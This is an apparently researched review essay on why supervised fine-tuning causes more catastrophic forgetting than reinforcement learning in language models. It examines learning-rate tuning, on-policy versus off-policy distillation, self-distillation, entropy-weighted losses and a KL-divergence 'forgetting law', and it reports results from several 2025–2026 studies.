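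Other experiments suggest that old answers needn't be so harmful. Chen and colleagues saved the answers from a GRPO run and used them for SFT, which gave slightly smaller gains than GRPO and only slightly more forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) used SFT to train a model on successful answers it had produced, with the help of extra feedback, before training. The trained model averaged 41.4 on held-out tests, compared with 41.8 for GRPO, and did slightly better than GRPO on the coding task both were trained on. The held-out gap is in the same direction as in the Self-SFT result, but it is tiny.

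### Does the advantage or the choice of prompts matter?

Lai and colleagues first proposed that the advantage limits forgetting. In the original version of their paper, they measured the harm of an update g as gᵀFg, where F is the Fisher information for the older tasks. They derived that the expected harm of an RL update is roughly the harm of an SFT update multiplied by the variance of the reward. This variance is at most 0.25 for rewards between 0 and 1, and it is 0.09 for a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time.

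Chen and colleagues reply that REINFORCE also forgets little, even though it uses no advantage estimate. The theorem also fits GRPO poorly. GRPO cancels the variance factor by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, yet it did best of the three RL methods that Lai and colleagues tried.

The June 2026 revision drops the theorem and instead credits RL's focus on questions within the model's ability. Lai and colleagues present this as an interpretation of their experiments rather than a proven cause. In those experiments, accuracy on earlier tasks fell from its peak by an average of 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 under GRPO. This focus also seems to have a drawback, since the final GRPO model scored 41.3% on PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, while the SFT model scored 62.2%.

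Self-SFT tests the revised explanation because it leaves out every prompt that the starting model failed five times. It still causes severe forgetting. Unlike Self-SFT, GRPO also skips prompts that the model always solves, but REINFORCE doesn't skip them either. Avoiding prompts that are too hard therefore isn't enough to prevent forgetting, though it may help.

### Familiar answers in a fixed dataset

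Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, attribute the difference to the text of the answers. They taught Qwen2.5-VL models to reassemble images cut into nine pieces, a task on which the models initially scored 0%. GRPO took 27,360 steps to bring the 7-billion-weight model to 75%. The researchers then had this model write solutions and used the correct ones to train the starting model with SFT. For comparison, they ran SFT with the same hyperparameters on solutions from GPT-4o.

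Both SFT models learned the puzzle, reaching 81% with the GRPO model's solutions and 78% with GPT-4o's. On RefCOCO, an older task of locating a described object, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 81.4% with the GRPO model's solutions and to 52.5% with GPT-4o's. GRPO itself kept it at 89.4%. The pattern was even clearer in mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SFT on the GRPO model's solutions gained more on the new task than SFT on GPT-4o's did, and instruction following slipped only from 80.6% to 80.0%, compared with a fall to 64.4% with GPT-4o's. So SFT can avoid most forgetting without sampling new answers during training, if it has suitable answers to train on.

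The GRPO model's solutions had lower perplexity under the starting model, which means that the starting model assigned their wording a higher probability. Zhang, Dong and colleagues also took reasoning from a brief RL run in which accuracy never reached 5%, and attached the correct answers to it. SFT on this data taught the puzzle and preserved older abilities about as well, even though most of the reasoning can't have led to the attached answers.

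*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives similar evidence from two models. SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, whose own outputs are presumably closer to those solutions. However, Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen hadn't, so Gemma also had more abilities to lose.

To explain why familiar text would protect older abilities, Zhang, Dong and colleagues use a symmetry. One small training step on text u, with learning rate η, changes the log-probability of text v by about

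η · ∇log π(u) · ∇log π(v)

and a step on v changes u by the same amount. They infer that if learning the older material made these solutions more likely, then training on the solutions should support the older material in return. The symmetry holds for a single step from the same weights. The inference needs more, because pretraining took a great many steps and some other part of its data may have made the solutions likely.

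The Self-SFT results are hard to reconcile with this view. Self-SFT trains on the starting model's own answers, so their wording should be at least as familiar to that model as the wording of the GRPO model's answers. The learning rate may explain the results. It was 1×10⁻⁴ for the small models of Chen and colleagues and 1×10⁻⁵ for the SFT runs of Zhang, Dong and colleagues, and familiar answers might protect a model only when the rate is low enough. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) also found that data generated to match the model reduced forgetting, but noted that answers from self-distillation can look typical of a model without matching its actual distribution.

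### Tokens that contradict a confident model

In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in individual tokens. They single out "confident conflicts", where the model gives the label low probability and its prediction has low entropy, meaning that nearly all the probability is on a few other tokens. RL data contain few of these conflicts because the model rarely samples tokens to which it assigns very low probability.

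Diao and colleagues argue that confident conflicts, where the model strongly prefers a different token from the label, produce very large gradients that overwrite existing knowledge. The size of a single gradient only partly supports this. When the label has a probability of 0.001 and another token has 99%, the gradient with respect to the token scores has a length of 1.41. When 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the length is 1.00. The two cases differ more in how much training has to change the scores. The label's score starts 6.9 below the top token's in the confident case, but equal to the other tokens' scores in the uncertain case. The damage may therefore come from many steps in the same direction.

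In a first experiment, training ignored tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, and forgetting nearly disappeared. The final method is gentler and multiplies each token's loss by the model's normalized entropy at that point. SFT on mathematics lowered Qwen3-4B's average on general tests from 81.1 to 76.5, while the entropy-weighted version lowered it only to 80.1. But this model had little room to improve in mathematics, since ordinary SFT raised its score only from 68.3 to 69.4. A harsher variant, which dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy whatever their probability, lowered the mathematics score from 68.3 to 65.6.

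Qwen2.5-32B is a better test, because SFT raised its mathematics score from 43.8 to 66.5. Entropy weighting reduced that gain by one point, but it also reduced the loss on general tests from 3.2 points to 1.1. For GLM4-9B, it reduced the loss from 6.0 points to 3.9. The method therefore helps, but the share of forgetting it removes varies by model.

Confident conflicts can't easily explain Self-SFT, because the starting model wrote the answers. They also can't explain the translation experiment by Scholz and colleagues. In each batch, about 2,600 tokens were in the lowest quarter for probability and about 2,800 were in the lowest quarter for entropy, but on average only 0.36 were in both. The model was uncertain when it gave a token low probability. Masking the conflicts left the general score at 55.0, no better than the 55.8 of ordinary SFT, and entropy weighting raised it only to 57.8.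 The average could hide a brief burst of conflicts at the start, since Scholz and colleagues identified them with the model as it trained. But masking would have removed those tokens too, and the general score still fell by more than 11 points.

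## The view that learning rate and tuning explain most of the difference

Comparisons of SFT with RL usually change the learning rate along with the source of the answers. Two studies from late 2026 separate these factors and conclude that SFT's reputation for forgetting comes largely from aggressive settings. Gentler settings avoid most of the forgetting while barely reducing performance on the new task. Their evidence about SFT is strong, but neither fully explains why RL can keep older abilities at learning rates where SFT loses them.

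### Changing the source of the answers and nothing else

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (September 2026), Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar ran their test with distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities. At each position in an answer, the loss compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The answer only provides the text before each position, so either the student (on-policy) or the teacher (off-policy) can write it. Switching from SFT to RL would change the reward and the amount of feedback per answer, as well as who writes the answer.

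The students were Llama models with 1 billion weights. The teachers were Llama models with 8 billion weights that had already learned the task, which was medical questions, chemistry questions or a three-number version of Countdown. The researchers tried both sources of answers with forward and reverse KL to the teacher, at learning rates of 1×10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻⁵. They trained each combination three times, for 150 steps each time.

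At the lower rate, the average score on seven tests of other abilities changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. These ranges cover both sources of answers and both KL directions, so the learning rate mattered far more than who wrote the answers. The lower rate also didn't reduce the student's accuracy on the new task by much. With forward KL, average accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% at both rates and with both sources. With reverse KL, it varied much more, from 35% to 72%.

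The researchers also tried intermediate learning rates on Countdown, and forgetting increased steadily with the rate. At equal rates, off-policy training caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison. In a single-seed experiment with a Qwen student at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, making the answers more typical of the student increased forgetting under forward KL, the opposite of what the on-policy account predicts.

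The result held when Piskorz and colleagues removed gradient clipping and when they estimated the KL from sampled tokens. It also held for mathematics problems with answers of about 620 tokens, several times longer than in the main experiments. In the mathematics experiment, the average score on other tests was about 41.4% at the lower learning rate and between 33.7% and 35.9% at the higher one, though each combination was run only once.

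### Learning rates and unchanged weights

The share of unchanged weights followed the same pattern. Between 85% and 90% of the weights stayed within 0.000001 of their starting values at the lower learning rate, compared with 52% to 60% at the higher one. Off-policy updates were at least as sparse as on-policy updates in every matched comparison.

Rounding could produce roughly these numbers. By Miahi and Belilovsky's arithmetic, a single step at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵ changes a weight's bf16 value only if the weight is smaller than about 0.003. At 5×10⁻⁵ the limit is about 0.013, close to the median weight in the models they studied. So if the training software kept no float32 copy of the weights, the higher rate should change about half of them and the lower rate far fewer.

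Piskorz and colleagues also looked up the learning rates used to train the released models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared. The median was 5×10⁻⁶ for the three SFT models and 5×10⁻⁷ for the nine RL-group models with published rates. This tenfold gap probably accounts for much of the difference in sparsity, but not all of it. The ORPO model's rate of 8×10⁻⁶ was higher than those of two of the three SFT models, yet far more of its weights stayed unchanged, so the number of steps or the objective must also matter.

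### What on-policy distillation leaves out

The test provides limited evidence about RL because on-policy distillation has a different training target. An RL step moves the model toward a reweighted version of itself. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text but the teacher sets the target, which can favor tokens that the student almost never chooses.

Training the student to match another model's wording can disrupt it a great deal. In some on-policy runs with forward KL, long stretches of the student's sampled answers were close to random text around steps 10 to 20, before the student recovered. RL on a verifiable reward has no comparable pull toward another model's wording. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sampling from the current model doesn't prevent forgetting by itself, but sampling combined with a reward still might.

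On-policy data did help in one respect. When the researchers tested students trained on three-number Countdown on a harder four-number version, those that had trained on more of their own text reached 10% to 15% higher accuracy, under both KL directions. This advantage didn't reliably last after further training with RL. The best final results came from students distilled off-policy, some of which had started RL with accuracy near 0%.

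The source of the answers also affected style. When the researchers told a teacher to reason in Spanish, most students learned to do the same, but the student trained on-policy with reverse KL mostly kept to English. The teacher still gave sensible English continuations of English text, so this student could match it without changing language. The experiment had one run per condition.

### Retuning SFT against GRPO

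In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran SFT and RL (GRPO) on Llama models with the training data and evaluation code that Chen and colleagues had released. They then repeated SFT with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch. In each cell below, the first number is the gain on the trained task and the second is the average loss on five other tasks, in percentage points.

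| Starting model and task | SFT, original-style settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the on-policy account. Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting in this case, but the gentler run had none and still matched GRPO on the new task. Both runs used the same answers from the 70B model, so the source of the answers can't explain the change.

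The other rows are less favorable to SFT. Retuning SFT removed most of its forgetting in all of them, but GRPO kept more of the older abilities in both small models and learned more in the larger model on IFEval. SFT also had the advantage of being tried at new settings, while GRPO ran at only one setting per case. Joshi and colleagues left out Countdown, where GRPO had its largest lead in the original experiments, because the released SFT answers contained no reasoning.

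The paper by Chen and colleagues lists a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ for the 8B model, but Joshi and colleagues found a rate of 5×10⁻⁵ for SFT in the released training script. When they reran SFT at the higher rate, the model forgot nearly as much as in the published SFT runs, so those runs probably used the higher rate too. The GRPO reruns used 5×10⁻⁶. If the original GRPO runs did as well, SFT had ten times the learning rate of RL in the headline result for the 8B model.

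The IFEval row for the 8B model comes closest to a matched comparison. The gentler SFT run and the GRPO run both used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 32, and they lost nearly the same amount. The match isn't exact, since the learning rate stayed constant in the GRPO run but decreased during the SFT run, and GRPO sampled five answers per prompt.

The gentler runs took smaller steps, but their training as a whole was not clearly gentler. In the first row, the learning rate fell from 5×10⁻⁵ to 1×10⁻⁵, and the batch size from 128 to 16. The smaller batch gives eight times as many steps in the same two epochs. With a fifth of the learning rate, the gentler run could therefore have moved each weight up to 1.6 times as far. It forgot nothing, so the harm seems to come more from large steps than from the total length of the path. In their other experiments, Joshi and colleagues measured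 how far the weights moved, using three norms, and found no noticeable difference between the runs that forgot catastrophically and the runs that didn't.

### Self-distillation and the choice of settings

Most of their experiments compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues proposed in 2026. SDFT learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, as SFT does, but doesn't train on their text directly. The model first writes its own answer to a prompt. A second copy of the model then acts as the teacher, and sees both the prompt and the demonstration. At each token of the student's answer, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives with the help of the demonstration:

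L_SDFT = E[ Σ KL( π_T(·|x, y*, ŷ_<t) ‖ π(·|x, ŷ_<t) ) ], with ŷ from π

y* is the demonstration, ŷ is the student's answer, ŷ_<t is the part of it before token t, and the sum runs over its tokens. The teacher begins with the starting model's weights, and at each step they move 1% or 5% of the way toward the student's current weights. The target is therefore what a slightly older version of the student would output if given a good answer. SDFT is closer to RL than distillation from a larger model is, but it has no reward, and it gives the student a target for every token.

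Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers usually choose settings in the wrong way. Picking the run with the highest accuracy on the new task ignores what the model has lost. They instead pick the run with the highest value of

U = (gain on the new task) + (change in average accuracy on older tasks)

On chemistry questions, the SFT run that this rule selects for Qwen2.5-7B gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, so U is 33.2. Selecting on the new task alone gives a different run, which gained 2.2 points more and lost 7.1 points more.

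In the tool-use results, accuracy on the new task was a poor indicator of forgetting. SFT with a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64 reached 67.4% on tool use, but the average over six older tests fell from 65.0% to 54.3%. With a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, SFT reached 66.3% on tool use, and the older average fell only to 63.5%. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so the two runs differed by a single question on it, but they differed by more than nine points on the older tests.

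The same change worked when the model learned two tasks in a row. With aggressive settings in the second stage, SFT taught the model tool use well but erased much of the chemistry it had just learned. Gentler settings preserved the chemistry about as well as SDFT did.

Under the joint rule, SFT and SDFT did about equally well on two of three tasks. On chemistry, SDFT gained 37.0 points and lost 3.2 on older abilities, both slightly more than SFT. On tool use, both methods gained 28.5 points and lost between 2 and 3. SDFT did better on the third task, questions from the US bar exam, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, compared with 23.3 and 9.9 for SFT. The advantage was larger when older abilities could drop by no more than 3 points, with SDFT gaining 18.5 points and SFT 7.3.

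So on-policy training did help on the task where learning without forgetting was hardest. Model size doesn't seem to account for this, because a 14-billion-parameter model gave similar results. But models trained with SDFT also forgot severely at high learning rates, even though they wrote their own training text.

The rule depends on a value judgment, since it gives a point on one new task the same weight as a point in the average score across nine categories of older ability. A developer who cares more about safety behavior than chemistry would need different weights.

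Some of what the rule counts as forgetting may also be trouble producing a valid answer. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form answers, such as coding and math tests, but only by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. The tests cover different subjects, however, so this comparison can't show how much knowledge remained.

### Why smaller steps might forget less

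Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, had already found that SFT at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶ could teach medical calculations and product classification with much less damage to general abilities than at higher rates. Accuracy on the new task was usually similar to that at higher rates, but some low-rate runs fell noticeably short, and others still lost general ability.

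Their theory considers a model that must improve by a fixed amount Δ on the new data, measured by how well it predicts the text. Under certain assumptions, its loss on general data rises by at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ is the size of each step, in terms of how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, which fits the finding that a low rate doesn't always prevent forgetting. But the formula is only an upper limit. A tighter limit doesn't prove that the actual damage is smaller.

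A second result is that the largest step that keeps the damage below a chosen level is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of tokens per answer that the model gave a low probability. Four times as many such tokens would halve the safe step size. As the theory predicts, training on labels alone tolerated a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, while training on labels with written reasoning did better at 1×10⁻⁶.

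This suggests a way to combine the two accounts, in which the learning rate determines how much a model forgets and the source of the answers determines which learning rates are safe. A model's own answers contain few tokens to which it assigns low probability, so on-policy training might tolerate larger steps than SFT on answers from elsewhere. The distillation results don't support this, since both sources did similar damage at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵. But in distillation, the teacher's targets could conflict with the student's predictions even on text the student generated, so the idea may still hold for RL.

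In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trained four models with about 1 billion weights each on conversations, using several learning rates. At the same training loss, the models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the starting model's.

To find out why, the researchers measured the rotation and the training loss at points along each of the first 100 steps. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step's length, but each increase in length lowered the loss by less than the one before. For example, if a step of length a lowers the loss by a − a²/2 and rotates the representations by a, then a step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095 and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. For each unit of loss reduction, the small step rotates the representations by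 1.05 and the large one by 2. A model trained with large steps therefore changes more by the time it reaches the same loss.

The safe learning rate also depends on the starting model. Rofin and colleagues found that later pretraining checkpoints were more sensitive to small random changes in their weights and forgot more when fine-tuned at the same rate. In one model, SmolLM3, forgetting rose suddenly at the point in pretraining where its developers began to lower the learning rate. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that lowering the rate made the model more prone to forgetting. If so, a fine-tuning rate that is safe for one model may be harmful for another, and no single rate is a fair setting for SFT.

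These experiments compare runs at equal training loss, which doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on new examples. They also don't include RL, so they can explain why SFT forgets more at high learning rates but can't show whether RL follows the same curve.

Catalan-Tatjer and Geiping add, in *Learning-Forgetting Optimality in Supervised Finetuning*, that the trade-off can take two shapes. More learning can gradually bring more forgetting, or there can be a cliff, where a change in settings suddenly causes catastrophic forgetting without any further learning. The MMLU results for Llama 3.1 8B look like the second case, because the aggressive run learned less than the gentle one and lost 33 points more. A developer has to decide how much forgetting to accept only when the trade-off is gradual, since settings beyond a cliff are worse for both learning and forgetting.

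The choice of optimizer matters too, along with learning rate and batch size. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, report that SFT causes less forgetting when it uses the same optimizer as pretraining, with equal or better results on the new task.

### Where the experiments conflict

The main studies overlap less than their opposing conclusions suggest:

| Runs | Learning rate | Batch size and training length |
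|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, SFT on language tasks | 1×10⁻⁵ to 9×10⁻⁵ | 80 combinations of settings |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, GRPO on language tasks | 1×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ | 10 combinations of settings |
| Joshi and colleagues, rerun of the SFT by Chen and colleagues | 5×10⁻⁵ (8B), 1×10⁻⁴ (1B) | 128; 2 epochs |
| Joshi and colleagues, rerun of the GRPO by Chen and colleagues | 5×10⁻⁶ | 32; 2 epochs |
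| Joshi and colleagues, gentler SFT on the same tasks | 5×10⁻⁶ to 2×10⁻⁵ | 16 or 32; 2 epochs |
| Joshi and colleagues, SFT and SDFT on Qwen2.5-7B | 5×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻⁴ | 16, 32 or 64; 2 epochs |
| Piskorz and colleagues, distillation | 1×10⁻⁵ to 6×10⁻⁵ | 32; 150 steps (1 to 2 epochs) |

Joshi and colleagues disagree with Chen and colleagues mostly about settings. In Chen and colleagues' simulation with two bell curves, training with forward KL at a low learning rate preserved the old peak but never reached the new one. Their language models trained at low rates also fell short on the new task. But those runs used only Self-SFT, which trains a model on its own correct answers, and a small model may learn less from these than from a 70B model's answers. When Joshi and colleagues used the 70B model's answers, with a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, the 1B model learned more on MMLU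 than in the aggressive run, and nearly as much on IFEval.

Their case against low rates does have some merit. In the Qwen experiments, a third epoch at a low rate improved chemistry performance only slightly and didn't match the gains from two epochs at a higher rate. Low rates can therefore make SFT somewhat less accurate on the new task, but this loss is usually much smaller than the loss of older abilities they prevent.

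Tuning is a harder explanation to apply to the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who swept overlapping learning rates for both methods and compared the best trade-offs. A single bad setting for SFT therefore couldn't have produced the gap. Their range for SFT included 3×10⁻⁵, the rate at which Joshi and colleagues found a good SFT run on the same chemistry dataset.

The two sets of chemistry results partly agree. In both, SFT could learn a good deal with limited forgetting, but the last few points of accuracy came with much more. The disagreement is about whether RL can gain those last points without the extra forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it can, using a 3B model. Joshi and colleagues used a 7B model and didn't run GRPO on chemistry, so their experiment doesn't test this. The most useful next test would be to run GRPO on that 7B model and compare it with their tuned SFT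 at the same accuracy.

If GRPO forgets little at learning rates as high as 5×10⁻⁵, the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. The overlap in learning rates makes the comparison fairer, but GRPO might still move a model less than SFT does at the same rate. RL estimates its gradient from a small number of scored answers, so the direction of its steps is noisy and the steps partly cancel out.

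### Robustness to the choice of settings

Even if well-tuned SFT can match an on-policy method, the on-policy method may be easier to tune. On all three tasks, SDFT had a wider range of learning rates between mild and catastrophic forgetting than SFT did, and past that range it usually forgot less. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar difference for reward-based RL. It trained a Qwen model on image classification with GRPO and SFT, varying the learning rate and training length. GRPO caused very little forgetting at any setting tested. SFT was highly sensitive to its settings, and the high learning rates that most improved its performance on the new task caused catastrophic forgetting in other domains.

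The same study tested whether the damage was more than a change in answer format. After training models on spatial reasoning with SFT and GRPO, the researchers took out each model's vision encoder, the part that processes images, and retrained it. The SFT model's encoder still did worse than the original, while the GRPO model's encoder did about as well as the original. At least some of the damage from SFT was therefore in the representations.

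On-policy sampling doesn't always make training robust to the learning rate. In the distillation experiments, on-policy training was about as sensitive to it as off-policy training. SDFT and GRPO may be robust because their targets come from the model itself or a recent copy of it, rather than from a separate teacher, but no experiment has isolated the effect of this difference.

Careful tuning of SFT needn't take many runs. Joshi and colleagues started with the smallest batch size and lowered the learning rate whenever the older abilities dropped by more than 2 points. This took four runs per task instead of 21, and it found the best settings on two of three tasks. Checking only general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests led to the same choices as the full set of tests. SDFT takes about 1.9 times as much compute to train as SFT, and its benefits also depend on tuning.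 *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) started its SDFT sweep at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, so it would have missed the rate of 1×10⁻⁵ that worked best for SDFT on tool use in the 14B model.

Tuning of this kind can protect only the abilities that a developer tests and others that decline along with them. Three tests were enough in the Qwen experiments because most of the older abilities declined together. An ability that declined separately could be lost without affecting the choice of settings, and a method that forgets little at every reasonable setting would protect better against that.

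## Whether divergence from the starting model predicts forgetting

Learning rates, training answers and the choice of method all affect forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues propose that they do so through a single quantity, the base-to-tuned KL divergence measured on the new task. According to their "empirical forgetting law", two models with the same divergence should forget roughly the same amount, whether they were trained with SFT or RL. A developer could then estimate forgetting during training from the new task's prompts, without testing older abilities. Divergence predicts forgetting very closely in a small network and less closely in their language models, and other groups have found a still weaker relation.

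### Two tasks in one small network

Searching for a predictor requires many runs, and RL on a language model takes too much compute to repeat that often or to run until it converges. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore designed ParityMNIST, a task for a three-layer network. The network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, just as a mathematics question can have many correct solutions. The older task is FashionMNIST, in which the network sorts small pictures of clothing into ten types. An extra input indicates which task to perform.

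The researchers pretrained the network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, labeling each digit image with a random digit of the same parity. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. One SFT dataset labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 and 4 for even digits, and 1 and 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any answer with the right parity.

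With 15 learning rates, two schedules and either one or two epochs, each method had 60 combinations of settings. Saving networks partway through training brought the total to about 500 networks per method. Networks from the same run resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than 500, but far larger than would be feasible in any language-model study.

RL and both SFT datasets followed the same curve when forgetting was plotted against base-to-tuned KL, even though the two SFT datasets gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. The researchers also tried other measures of change. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve accounts for.

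| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Base-to-tuned KL | 0.96 |
| Tuned-to-base KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |

An example suggests why base-to-tuned KL predicts forgetting best. Suppose the starting network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 20%, and SFT teaches it to answer 0. When the 0 has reached 96% and the other four have 1% each, base-to-tuned KL is 2.1, tuned-to-base KL is 1.4, and total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is 0.76. When the 0 has reached 99.96%, base-to-tuned KL has risen to 5.8, but the other two measures are close to their limits, with tuned-to-base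 KL at only 1.6 and total variation at 0.80. Base-to-tuned KL therefore keeps growing after the network's answers have practically stopped changing. The weights are still changing then, and clothing accuracy may still be falling.

Some of the correlation is unsurprising, since longer training at a higher learning rate raises both KL divergence and forgetting. The fact that different methods fall on the same curve is better evidence for a law relating the two than the high R².

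The theorem on KL-minimal solutions is about tuned-to-base KL, which is not the measure used in the law. In this network, the two measures predict forgetting almost equally well, so the mismatch matters little here.

The Fisher-weighted norm predicted forgetting surprisingly poorly. It was the only measure to use images from the older task, and for small weight changes it should approximate the divergence on that task. This suggests that the weights moved too far for the approximation to hold, or that the norm left out important interactions between weights.

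ParityMNIST also links its two tasks more tightly than most pairs of language tasks. The same ten outputs stand for both digits and clothing, and in the usual numbering 0 is a T-shirt and 1 is a pair of trousers. Teaching the network to answer only 0 or 1 makes outputs 2 to 9 less likely on digits. If that change carries over to clothing, the network will start misclassifying coats and shoes. Base-to-tuned KL on digits measures how much less likely those outputs have become. Training a language model on chemistry needn't interfere with its coding so directly.

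In the language models, a quadratic curve relating forgetting to KL divergence had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. That may be right, but other influences on forgetting could also produce scatter of this size.

### Changing the divergence through the labels

Two further experiments on ParityMNIST changed the training labels to test whether KL does more than correlate with forgetting. For one of them, the researchers calculated the distribution over correct digits that is closest to the starting network's. As in the earlier three-answer example, this is the network's own distribution with the wrong answers filtered out. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than RL did. That is consistent with the earlier example, where ordinary policy gradient ended somewhat above the minimum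 KL.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained a network with RL and then used its outputs as SFT labels for a new one. The new network matched the RL-trained one on both digits and clothing, within noise. The two results show that SFT can cause as little forgetting as RL if its labels have the right distribution.

These results are weaker evidence that KL itself causes forgetting. Labels drawn from the network's own distribution lower the KL, but they also require smaller changes to the outputs and don't favor one correct digit over another. Any of these could be protecting the older task. The results also don't show which direction of KL matters, because the same labels have the lowest KL in both directions.

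Shenfeld and colleagues also found that training steps that changed the KL on digits more tended to point closer to the direction that raises the loss on clothing. They measured this alignment only by angle, so the pattern isn't just due to larger steps changing both the KL and the loss more. It is still a correlation, and it comes from the same small network.

Evidence from language models that divergence predicts forgetting is mixed. In experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Zhang, Dong and colleagues, models trained with SFT on the outputs of a GRPO run retained older abilities fairly well, though not quite as well as models trained with GRPO. But models trained with Self-SFT, the nearest practical match to the KL-minimal labels, forgot a great deal.

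### Tests in other language models

Chen and colleagues tested the law directly in two of their models. Each cell below gives the base-to-tuned KL on the new task, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Starting model and task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
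| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row, as the law predicts. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the run with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. The correlation across all 18 runs is 0.52, so a linear fit has an R² of only 0.27.

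Pooling the runs is a somewhat unfair test of the law, because KL depends heavily on the task and on the length of the answers. Llama reached a KL of 70.6 on Countdown without forgetting anything, while Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 on MMLU. A developer would therefore have to calibrate the curve for each model and task before using KL to predict forgetting.

The four reversals within rows avoid this problem, but none is decisive. In Llama's Countdown runs, the losses differ by only 1.1 points. In Qwen's Countdown runs, the two KL values are within 6% of each other, which is a small gap for estimates from 100 examples.

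The runs also reached different accuracy on the new task. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a study of on-policy self-distillation, assumes the law but applies it only to models with equal success on the new task. With that restriction, the table isn't a strict test of the law. But the restriction would also make the law less useful. Runs in an ordinary search over learning rates usually differ in how much they learn, so the law couldn't be used to rank them by forgetting.

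Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, ran a separate test while teaching models new facts from documents. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on either invented news stories or biomedical texts, then correlated each model's KL divergence on the training documents with its losses in instruction following and mathematics. All four correlations were positive for the news stories, from 0.22 to 0.54, but three of the four were negative for the biomedical texts, the lowest being −0.55.

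Each of these correlations is based on six trained models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and none does. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting, which left less to predict, and the experiment included no RL. The results suggest that the law isn't strong enough to rank a handful of similar methods, but they can't refute it.

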